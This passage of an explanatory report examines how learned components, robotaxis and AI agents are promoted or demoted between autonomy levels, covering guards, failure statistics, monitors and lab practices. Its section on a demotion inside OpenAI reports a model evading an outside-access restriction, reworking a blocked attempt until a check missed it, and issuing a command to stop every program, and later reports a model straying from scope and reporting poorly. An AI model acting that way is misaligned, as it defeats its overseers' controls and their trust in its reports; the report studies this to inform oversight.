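Engineers answer that this is what hazard analysis is for. In the formation study, for example, the analysis found dangers that a simple rule about distance would miss, such as flying through the turbulent wake of the leader's engines. But the filter doesn't guard against all of them. Passing through the wake quickly may be harmless, while staying in it could wear out the aircraft or make it lose control. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat the wake as a "soft" constraint. The network learns to avoid it and the safety pilot watches for it, so protection from this hazard depends on the training and human attention that a guard was supposed to make less important.

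Several guards with different limits can cover more hazards than one. The VISTA's own monitor can check speed and the angle of the wings even if the filter ignores them. But people still have to think of the limits. Some of the 14 common causes listed in the formation study came from interviews with the people involved, and the list would miss any danger that none of them had met or imagined.

### Was it the guard or the level?

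A learned component usually gets a guard and a restricted autonomy level at the same time. For instance, it may fly an aircraft only in good weather, with a pilot ready to take over. If nothing goes wrong, it is hard to know whether the guard or the restrictions kept the flights safe.

The clearest comparison is the simulation by Mehmood and colleagues. Three aircraft came within 175 feet of each other with the networks alone, but no closer than 1,602 feet with the guard. The starting positions and the autopilot were the same, so the guard's check on the networks caused the increase in distance.

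The formation test would be much harder to interpret, because a network with no filter might also complete a few flights safely. Flights would take place in daylight, well above the ground and away from other traffic, while the leader flew planned manoeuvres. To help separate the causes of a safe flight, the test team plans to first try the filter with a scripted controller and replace the real leader with a simulated one. Later it would compare a network trained with the guard to one trained without it.

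An older test shows another way to measure a guard's contribution. In the Have Raider flights, which Hobbs and colleagues date to 2015, an automatic collision-avoidance system recorded when it would have acted but never took control. The safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding a collision. This is shadow operation, in which a component runs on live inputs and engineers record its decisions without letting them take effect. Before giving a guard control, engineers can use these records to count how often it would have intervened needlessly. The records are less useful for judging whether the escape manoeuvres would have worked.

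Service records also reflect several causes at once. Between 1970 and 2025, the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in every 650 million flight hours, while flight hours rose eightfold. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS is widely considered an important contributor. But radar, transponders and air traffic control improved over the same period, so the fall doesn't show how much TCAS contributed. The modelled factors of 8 and 62 isolate its effect better, but the higher one assumes that both crews follow its advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. TCAS was allowed to advise crews but not to steer, so its protection depended on the authority it had been given as well as on its calculations.

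After the Tempe crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar and let Volvo's emergency braking stay active while the computer was driving. The operator's job stayed the same, so a scale based only on the human's role would have given both versions of the car the same grade.

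## When has a learned component earned the next stage?

Promotion gives a component more control authority, and demotion takes some away. A guard can limit the damage at each stage, but someone still has to decide when the component is ready for the next one. The usual evidence is a record of good performance at the current stage, which proves less than people tend to expect.

### What a clean record proves

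If a component completes *n* independent operations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, as in certification. If the online shop's coding agent has made 1,000 repairs without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the company wants a rate below one in 10,000 before it promotes the agent, it needs about 30,000 repairs without a failure.

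An agent that barely meets the target will probably fail this test. The table gives the chance of 30,000 clean repairs for agents of different quality.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

The company could allow for bad luck by deciding in advance to accept one failure in about 47,000 repairs, or two in about 63,000. It shouldn't restart the count after each failure. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a better than even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts, and the company would then promote it based on that run alone.

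For cars, the test mileage required becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

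Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a developer would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The human rate has also fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and it might change again before the test ended.

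Because injuries are more common than deaths, a developer could show that its cars match the human rate for reported injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months of driving by the same fleet. But a car that avoids minor collisions could still be bad at avoiding the rare deadly ones. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence arrives.

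### Starting with some confidence

Developers have usually tested a car in simulation and on closed tracks before it reaches a public road. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how this evidence can justify a short period of operation, and how a safe record in that period can then justify a longer one. They ask whether the system is likely to get through a limited period without an accident, which is much easier to answer than whether its accident rate is low enough for a lifetime of use.

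The theorem by Bishop and colleagues requires one number from the developer, the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault. With probability 1 − *P*, the system has a fault that will eventually cause an accident, and nobody knows how often the fault appears. Other methods require the developer to guess a full probability distribution for the accident rate. Bishop and colleagues instead assume the worst distribution compatible with *P*, so the developer can't make the result look better than it is by guessing a convenient distribution.

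Suppose the system has completed some amount of operation without an accident, and the developer wants to know about the next *k* times as much. The chance of getting through it is at least the smallest value that this expression takes for any *x* between 0 and 1:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Here *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the same clean record. With *P* = 0.8 and *k* = 3, the worst case is *x* ≈ 0.61, and the expression comes to about 0.90. A fault of this kind had a 61% chance of staying hidden so far, but has only a 22% chance of staying hidden through the next period, which is three times as long. This is the worst case because a more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer.

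The calculation depends only on the ratio of future to past operation, so it works the same way for hours, miles or repairs. The table lists the *P* a developer needs for three levels of confidence that future operation will be accident-free.

| Future operation, as a multiple of the past | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
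| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A clean record helps most when the next step is small. To be 95% confident that a system can drive 100 times further without failing, a developer must already have been about 95% confident before the first mile.

Bishop and colleagues apply this to a test fleet. Each car drives 10,000 km a month, and the developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million km. Over the first 100 vehicle-months, this rate adds only about 1% to the risk, so they treat it as zero for that period. The developer wants a 90% chance of no accident at each step, which makes *k* equal to 3.

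1. One car drives for a month without an accident, which supports three more vehicle-months.
2. Three cars drive for the second month. The record is now four vehicle-months, which supports another 12.
3. Nine cars drive for the third month. The record is now 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or just over four months for the same nine cars.

Taking repeated steps with a risk of up to 10% each doesn't make an accident nearly certain, because most of the risk at every step comes from the same doubt about whether the system is faulty. If the 80% is justified, the chance of an accident over the first 100 vehicle-months is at most about 21%. A regulator might still find that too high for a public road and could demand a higher *P* or smaller steps.

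A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. A record that would cover a fixed fleet for three times as long as it has already operated then covers the growing fleet for only the same length of time as it has already operated. Suppose instead that five vehicles work on a restricted site for two years, after which a factory adds ten a month. The period with 95% confidence of no accident falls to about ten months as soon as the new vehicles start to arrive. If the factory begins with three a month and moves to ten a year later, the period never falls below 15.4 months. A developer can therefore use the theorem to decide how fast to promote as well as whether to promote.

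### Where does the first confidence come from?

The theorem can't be used to check the developer's value of *P*, and experienced engineers have been badly wrong about such things. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

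Strigini (2025) explained in workshop slides why a small doubt about a safety analysis matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the risk of an accident is one in 10 million per mission, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, so making the main analysis more precise would hardly help.

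Strigini suggests looking for a backup claim that would hold even if the main one failed. If the assessor could show that the risk in that case was no worse than one in 10,000, the overall risk would fall to about one in 100,000. A guard could support such a claim for the landing network, as long as the guard didn't depend on the analysis that turned out to be wrong.

The theorem also has conditions that a developer has to meet:

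- The system and the way people use it stay the same.
- Each operation has the same chance of an accident, and one accident doesn't make another more likely.
- Past operations are a fair sample of future ones. A summer of driving says little about winter, and one test car can't sample every region where a future fleet will drive.
- No accident has happened. After even one, the method gives no confidence in future operation.

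Bishop and colleagues think these conditions could hold for a heavy truck in a mine or a self-moving crane in a factory. They are much less confident about cars for the general public, which depend on machine learning, receive frequent updates and drive almost anywhere. The method suits those cars only for their first period of operation.

The prior claim also limits what the operating record can later show. If a developer begins by claiming only that the accident rate is below one in 1,000, the method will still treat the rate as one in 1,000 after a billion accident-free operations. To support a lower rate, the developer has to keep adding other evidence, such as more simulation or formal verification, while the system operates.

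### Errors that people corrected

An accurate record can still mislead if it measures the component together with its human reviewer. Suppose the coding agent has made 1,000 repairs, the programmer rejected 20 of them as dangerous, and nothing has broken in the shop. This record supports a failure rate below 0.3% for the agent and programmer together, but the agent's own rate is about 2%. If the company lets repairs go live automatically because the shop has had no trouble, it should expect about 20 dangerous repairs in the next 1,000.

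The company could avoid this mistake by counting every rejection as a failure, but interventions are harder to interpret in a moving car. When an operator brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how an assessor can use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what the car would have done. The reconstruction has to include other road users, who might have swerved or slowed. It is only as accurate as the model used to produce it, and the paper's statistics don't account for uncertainty about whether it is correct.

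The same difficulty affects a guard's record. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by intervening when a car's planned movement is safe or by allowing a dangerous one. A log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish between them, although the first may annoy a passenger and the second may kill a pedestrian. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Developers therefore have to decide what to log before the first stage starts, because they can't recover the missing detail when they want to move to the next stage.

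### New conditions and new versions

Promotion often widens the operating domain, and a good average can hide how little evidence there is for the new conditions. If only 300 of a car's 30,000 failure-free trips were at night, the full set supports a failure rate below one in 10,000, but the night trips alone support only a rate below one in 100. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how well a learned component performs, therefore keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

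Evidence from the old conditions can still count for something. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a new area where 9% of scenarios are difficult, instead of 14%. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be no less safe there, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old area count for about as much as 120 in the new one. With 200 clean scenarios in the new area, adding the old 1,000 raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to about 90%. The old evidence is heavily discounted even though the new area is easier, and promotions usually move a component into harder conditions.

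Updates cause a similar problem, because a retrained network is a different component. Suppose a component makes 1,000 decisions a day and its developer updates it every two weeks. No version will make more than 14,000 decisions, so none can reach the 30,000 failure-free decisions that a target of one failure in 10,000 requires.

Bishop and colleagues argue that if a developer can show that an update didn't make the system less safe, the old version's record can be applied to the new one. Any error would then make the new version look less safe than it is. But they doubt that repairs to machine-learning systems always help. Fixing one mistake can introduce another, so the failure rate may go up and down without ever declining steadily. A developer who wants to keep using the old record has to test for new mistakes as well as for the one that prompted the repair.

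A guard's service record may also stop being good evidence once the network it watches is updated. A monitor that caught every dangerous plan from the old network may miss the new network's different mistakes. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it watches. A Simplex guard with a valid proof doesn't have this problem.

### Shadow operation

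Before a component gets any control authority, its developers can run it in shadow operation while a person or an older system does the job. The landing network could process data from thousands of approaches this way, and a wrong estimate would harm nobody. Because the inputs are real, shadow operation can reveal conditions missing from the training data, such as an unusual pattern of runway lights.

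Shadow operation works best for components whose output can be checked against later events. If a network predicts that a cyclist will turn left, its developers can wait a few seconds and see whether the cyclist does. Salako and Muhammad point out that later data can show the right answer only when the component's decision doesn't affect what happens next. In shadow operation the decision never does, so predictions are easy to check.

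Decisions are harder to check. If a shadow driver would have braked and the human driver carried on safely, braking may have been unnecessary, or the human may have been lucky. Scoring the component by how often it agrees with people would count a decision better than the human's as an error.

Shadow operation also misses the effects of the component's own actions. Human pilots keep an aircraft close to the correct path, so the shadow network mostly receives images of the runway from there. If the network were steering and the aircraft drifted a few metres to one side, the next image would come from an angle the network had seldom encountered. Its next estimate might then be worse, and the aircraft might drift further. Thousands of good shadow estimates would not reveal this problem, how other people react to the component, or whether the fallback controller takes over smoothly. Engineers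 can look for such effects in simulation, where the component's commands change what happens next, and then let it make small corrections under a guard.

### A promotion rule for AI agents

Many scales for AI agents describe the levels without giving rules for moving between them. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes such rules. It grades each of an agent's skills separately, so an agent could answer routine emails alone while a person still approved every contract it drafted. Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, and the framework bears the company's name.

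| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observes people at work and produces nothing | Carries on with the work |
| L0 | Writes drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Produces work for actual use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| L2 | Does the work alone | Steps in for exceptions |

A person can move a skill from Pre-L0 to L0 after a period of observation. For each later promotion, the system examines a batch of consecutive outputs and measures how many of them a person corrected. The skill moves up only if:

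- the correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier
- the correction rate is below a fixed limit
- enough outputs pass an automatic quality check, if a validated one exists
- a person authorises the promotion, and the system records it

The system demotes a skill without waiting for authorisation as soon as its correction rate gets too high or its inputs look too unfamiliar. To move back up, the skill has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Demotion should be easier than promotion because an unnecessary demotion usually wastes some time, while a late one may cause an accident.

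The recorded authorisation also makes a named person answerable for each promotion, and grading by skill prevents a good record with emails from justifying autonomy with contracts. But the measurements provide less evidence than they appear to. If an agent's true correction rate never changes, random variation will still make the latest batch better than the earlier one almost half the time. An agent that needed no corrections from the start could never meet the first condition, since its rate can't fall below zero. Even a batch of 100 outputs with no errors is evidence only that the error rate is below about 3%.

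The correction rate also depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If an agent made a dangerous mistake in 5% of its outputs and reviewers caught the same share of those mistakes, the correction rate would be about 0.7%. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend occasionally planting errors to check that reviewers are paying attention. The results of those checks could be a condition for promotion, but the formula doesn't include them.

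At L2, where demotion matters most, people no longer review each output, so the correction rate is a much less reliable measure of errors. Even if the company could count every failure, it would be slow to detect a change. If an agent's failure rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the first failure would take about 1,000 outputs on average, and the company would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. For rare and serious failures, the system needs earlier warning signs, such as near misses, unfamiliar inputs or interventions by a guard.

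Nobody has yet shown that the scheme promotes and demotes agents at the right times. Weber and Taneja report a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each part, in which one language model wrote advice and another scored it from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, then returned to 0.957 when the system used a different way of generating answers. The pilot tested the scoring and the switch between methods, but no skill moved up or down a tier. It also had no significance tests, and the second model scored the advice before any human reviewed it.

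### From advice to control in Google's data centres

The system that manages cooling in Google's data centres is a clear example of a learned component that moved from advice to control. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI company, built neural networks that predicted how changes to pumps, fans and chillers would affect a data centre's energy use. At first the system recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. DeepMind reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40% in a live test.

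The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. In August 2018 DeepMind and Google announced that the system was now controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the results of many possible actions, and chose those that would save the most energy within the safety limits.

The engineers added several safeguards when they gave the system control. It discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. It checked the remaining actions against limits the operators had written, and a local control system in the data centre checked them again against its own limits. If something went wrong, conventional rules took over the cooling, and operators could switch to those rules at any time. The engineers also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving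 up some savings for reliability.

According to DeepMind, the savings grew from about 12% when direct control began to about 30% some nine months later, as the system collected more data. The advisory stage had let operators see what the networks would do before the networks took control, and the operators' complaints about the workload showed that the arrangement wasn't sustainable. That stage could not test the automatic handover to the conventional rules, because the networks were not yet in control. DeepMind's announcement did not include the number of rejected commands or handovers, which outsiders would need to judge whether the networks had become reliable or safe operation depended mostly on the guards.

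Later trials tested the method in other buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jerry Luo and others from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane Technologies reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. These savings are useful but much smaller than those in Google's own data centres, so the data-centre results were a poor guide to savings elsewhere. One difficulty was learning from old records, which cover only the settings that a building's existing controller chose and so provide little evidence about settings that a better controller might try. Shadow operation has the same limitation.

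Cooling is a favourable case for promotion because it has three advantages that driving lacks: temperatures change slowly, conventional rules can take over within minutes, and a mistake usually wastes energy or strains equipment.

### Robotaxis in California

In California, a company that wants to run driverless taxis needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, for testing without one, and for deployment, which means use by the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Each permit can restrict where, how fast, at what hours and in what weather the cars may drive.

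Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through these stages in San Francisco. It received a permit for driverless testing in 2020 and one for deployment in 2021. In 2022 the commission let it charge for driverless rides, at first only at night, on certain streets and at up to 30 miles an hour. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

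On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but still allowed it to test with a driver. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide soon afterwards, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

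The earlier stages were unlikely to reveal this fault. Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible and becomes dangerous only when somebody is under the car. During testing with a driver, the driver would probably have taken over after any serious collision, so the software would rarely have pulled over by itself. The driver's supervision made those tests safe, but it also meant they gave little evidence of how the software would behave after a serious collision without a driver.

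Demotion took three weeks, partly because the regulator depended on the company for information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the car dragging the pedestrian. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the whole video for officials, but that connection problems had probably kept them from seeing it clearly. The firm also found that the staff had not mentioned the dragging. An automatic rule for demotion would have had the same weakness if it relied on what Cruise reported.

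Waymo passed through the same stages and built up a much longer record. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and the human rates from police records for the same cities. They adjusted the human figures for the kinds of street Waymo drives on and for injuries that people don't report to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo's website later extended the count to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, with similar reductions.

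This is strong evidence about injuries. The difference is far larger than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example, so Waymo needed far fewer miles to show it. The evidence about deaths is weaker, because 127 million miles is less than half of the 275 million that a developer would need to drive without a death. The miles also come from several versions of the software, so the newest version may be better or worse than the average. The human rates depend on the adjustments, but only very large errors in those adjustments would remove a difference of 80% or more.

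Crash counts also miss some faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had illegally driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. No car had hit a child, so the fault hardly showed in the injury figures. The same month, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, who couldn't keep up. A small test fleet would have coped, because the problem arose from hundreds of cars sending requests at once. Statistics that treat each trip as independent will underestimate the risk of such events.

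Since July 2026, a California law has let police officers issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Officers previously had nobody to ticket. These notices could give the DMV evidence of faults from a source other than the company, before those faults cause injuries.

In April 2025 the DMV also proposed that a company complete at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before applying for the next, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would support only a claim that a car crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers had one reported crash in about 530,000 miles, according to Kalra and Paddock's figures. The minimum can therefore stop a company from skipping a stage, but the decision to move a car to the next stage would have to depend mostly on other evidence.

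The same proposal would give the DMV more ways to demote a company, such as limiting its fleet size, its speed, or the areas and weather it can operate in. Regulators may act sooner if they can impose smaller restrictions, because these require less evidence than closing the whole service.

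## How are general-purpose models and AI agents given autonomy in stages?

California's robotaxi permits specify who may ride in the cars, as well as where and how fast the cars may drive. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, similarly decide who may use a model and what it may do. They can give more people access in stages, for example starting with their own staff, then adding a few outside testers and then the public. They can also expand the model's permissions, from answering questions to running code, changing files or spending money without asking first.

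Limiting access to a small group protects mainly against malicious users. It does much less to prevent an agent's own harmful actions, because an agent can delete the wrong files as easily for a trusted employee as for a stranger. Narrow permissions reduce both risks, but they make the model less useful to everyone.

### Staging by audience

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, and released only the smallest. It feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. By November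 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay gave researchers time for this work, but OpenAI didn't fully control the pace. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version. OpenAI also couldn't take back a model once people had downloaded it.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on that release, later described six degrees of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023):

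- Fully closed: only the developer can use the model.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps, as with GPT-2.
- Hosted: people use it through a service that the developer runs.
- Cloud or API: people's own programs can send it requests.
- Downloadable: people can get a copy of the model itself.
- Fully open: people also get the details of how the developer built it.

Further along the gradient, more outsiders can study the model, but the developer has less control over misuse. The gradient doesn't cover what a model is allowed to do. For example, a program that summarises letters and one that pays bills could both use a model through an API, though the second can do far more damage. Scales of permission, such as ExxonMobil's Allowed Autonomy Levels, do cover what a model is allowed to do.

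### A demotion inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that was designed to work unattended for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed only its own staff to use the model, in a limited and monitored way, and withdrew it after seeing it take unwanted actions that the company's tests had not captured.

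In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to share a result only within the company, but the rules of its benchmark called for entrants to publish. The model followed the benchmark's rules and spent an hour getting around a restriction on outside access to do so. Earlier models had given up when they met this restriction. The restriction's clean record was therefore partly due to how easily those models gave up, and was not evidence that it would stop a more persistent one.

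In another incident, an automatic check blocked the model's attempt to access other systems' private solutions, and the model reworked the attempt until the check no longer detected it. OpenAI concludes that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result.

OpenAI made several changes before it restored access. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model further, partly so that the model would remember its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that examines the model's whole series of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. Finally, it gave users a better view of what the model had done.

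To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks.

Withdrawing the model was sensible, but the evidence for bringing it back is thin. OpenAI gives no counts, and its engineers already knew about the replayed situations, so the replay reveals little about failures they haven't seen yet. The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action, a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop in its computing environment, did no damage only because it timed out. That is minor if the rating depends on the outcome, but perhaps not if it depends on what the command would have done.

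The monitor also lets the user continue a paused session, which is necessary when the alarm is false. But Anthropic's planted errors showed that people approve many dangerous commands, so how well a pause protects depends on the user's judgement.

### Two releases and a refusal

OpenAI staged access to its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, by both who could use it and what it was allowed to do. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company rates how much a model could contribute to severe harm in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model rated "High" could make existing routes to such harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

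On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get access within days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for more people through a programme called Daybreak. Two people could therefore have different permissions for the same model. An expert who tests a hospital's defences, for example, may need functions that would be dangerous to give to an anonymous subscriber.

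OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) linked the decision to security, but OpenAI's stated reason was the model's conduct. The company wanted the model to be better at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

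Promotion was refused in this case. The two faults, straying outside the assigned job and reporting poorly on the work, are worse together than either alone. A user who gives an agent a narrow job relies on it to stay within that job. If it strays, its report may be the only thing the user reads afterwards, so a poor report can hide the mistake.

OpenAI also briefly paused training for its most capable systems. Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. As long as the barrier has no gaps, this restriction works even if a model misunderstands or ignores its instructions.

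On 17 November OpenAI released a successor in two versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that developers and Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users could use both from the first day.

InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models rate Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first public OpenAI model to rate High in self-improvement, the ability to speed up new AI development. In response, OpenAI expanded monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

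A higher rating didn't lead to a smaller audience. In September OpenAI began by giving access to selected organisations, but in November it immediately gave subscribers access to a model with the same cyber rating and a new High rating. This fits a framework in which the rating determines the safeguards rather than the number of users, but it makes the safeguards more important. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on use inside the company, which is reasonable after the events of July. Outsiders would need results from the same tests on both models to know whether GPT-6.2 stays within its authorisation better than GPT-6.1 did.

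OpenAI promised in September to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, and disclosed six cases, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Such reports may at least provide more information about failures.

### How much research does Claude lead?

OpenAI's self-improvement rating concerns what a model could do for AI research, while Anthropic measures how much of that research its model Claude already does. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one.

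| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally looks things up, suggests ideas or polishes text | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Direct most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
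| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5. At AL4, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run became unstable. Claude would read the records, test possible explanations and propose a fix. The researcher would correct Claude if it went wrong, and decide whether to use the fix. The online shop's coding agent works at about this level, since a programmer describes the fault and approves the repair.

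According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal messages and other records. If Claude describes its work in more detail than the researchers describe theirs, a model that reads both could overstate Claude's share. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Epoch AI also calls its own ratings on the scale quite subjective. A constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise, but a change in the rating model or in how staff keep records could exaggerate it.

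ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The tasks that Claude leads may therefore matter less to progress than their 26% share suggests. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder to check.

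AL4 describes how people and Claude divided a task, whereas ExxonMobil's levels limit in advance what an agent may do. One agent at AL4 might only be able to edit a draft, while another could start an expensive training run. The scale doesn't distinguish between them, so moving from AL3 to AL4 doesn't necessarily mean an agent is permitted to do more.

Anthropic separately reports that about 30,000 of its agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Like users' approval rates, the block rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions got through.

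A second system reviews the agents' records afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and that about 50 of them, or roughly one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that evaluators from several outside organisations will get access comparable to its own risk teams' access. These evaluators could plant dangerous actions to find out how many the two systems miss.

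### Rules between an agent and its tools

The simplest rule-based limits on an agent are permission rules, which allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. For the shop's coding agent, a rule might forbid opening customer records. The software around the model can enforce this rule even if the model ignores an instruction never to open the records.

Checks on tool calls examine each request in more detail. If the shop gave its agent a refund tool, a small program could confirm that the order existed and that nobody had already refunded it, then refuse any amount over £50. The program would also need to limit the daily total, because a thousand refunds of £49 would each fall under the £50 limit.

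For some technical work, engineers can also test a proposal with a validated solver, a program whose calculations they have checked against known results. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a system that combines such solvers with learned agents and a rules engine. They built it at the company MSBAI for work such as simulating aircraft and tracking objects in orbit. A request goes through several steps:

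1. A language model translates the request into records that state types, units, sources and uncertainty. It makes no consequential decisions.
2. Specialised agents, many of them learned, propose and rank possible actions.
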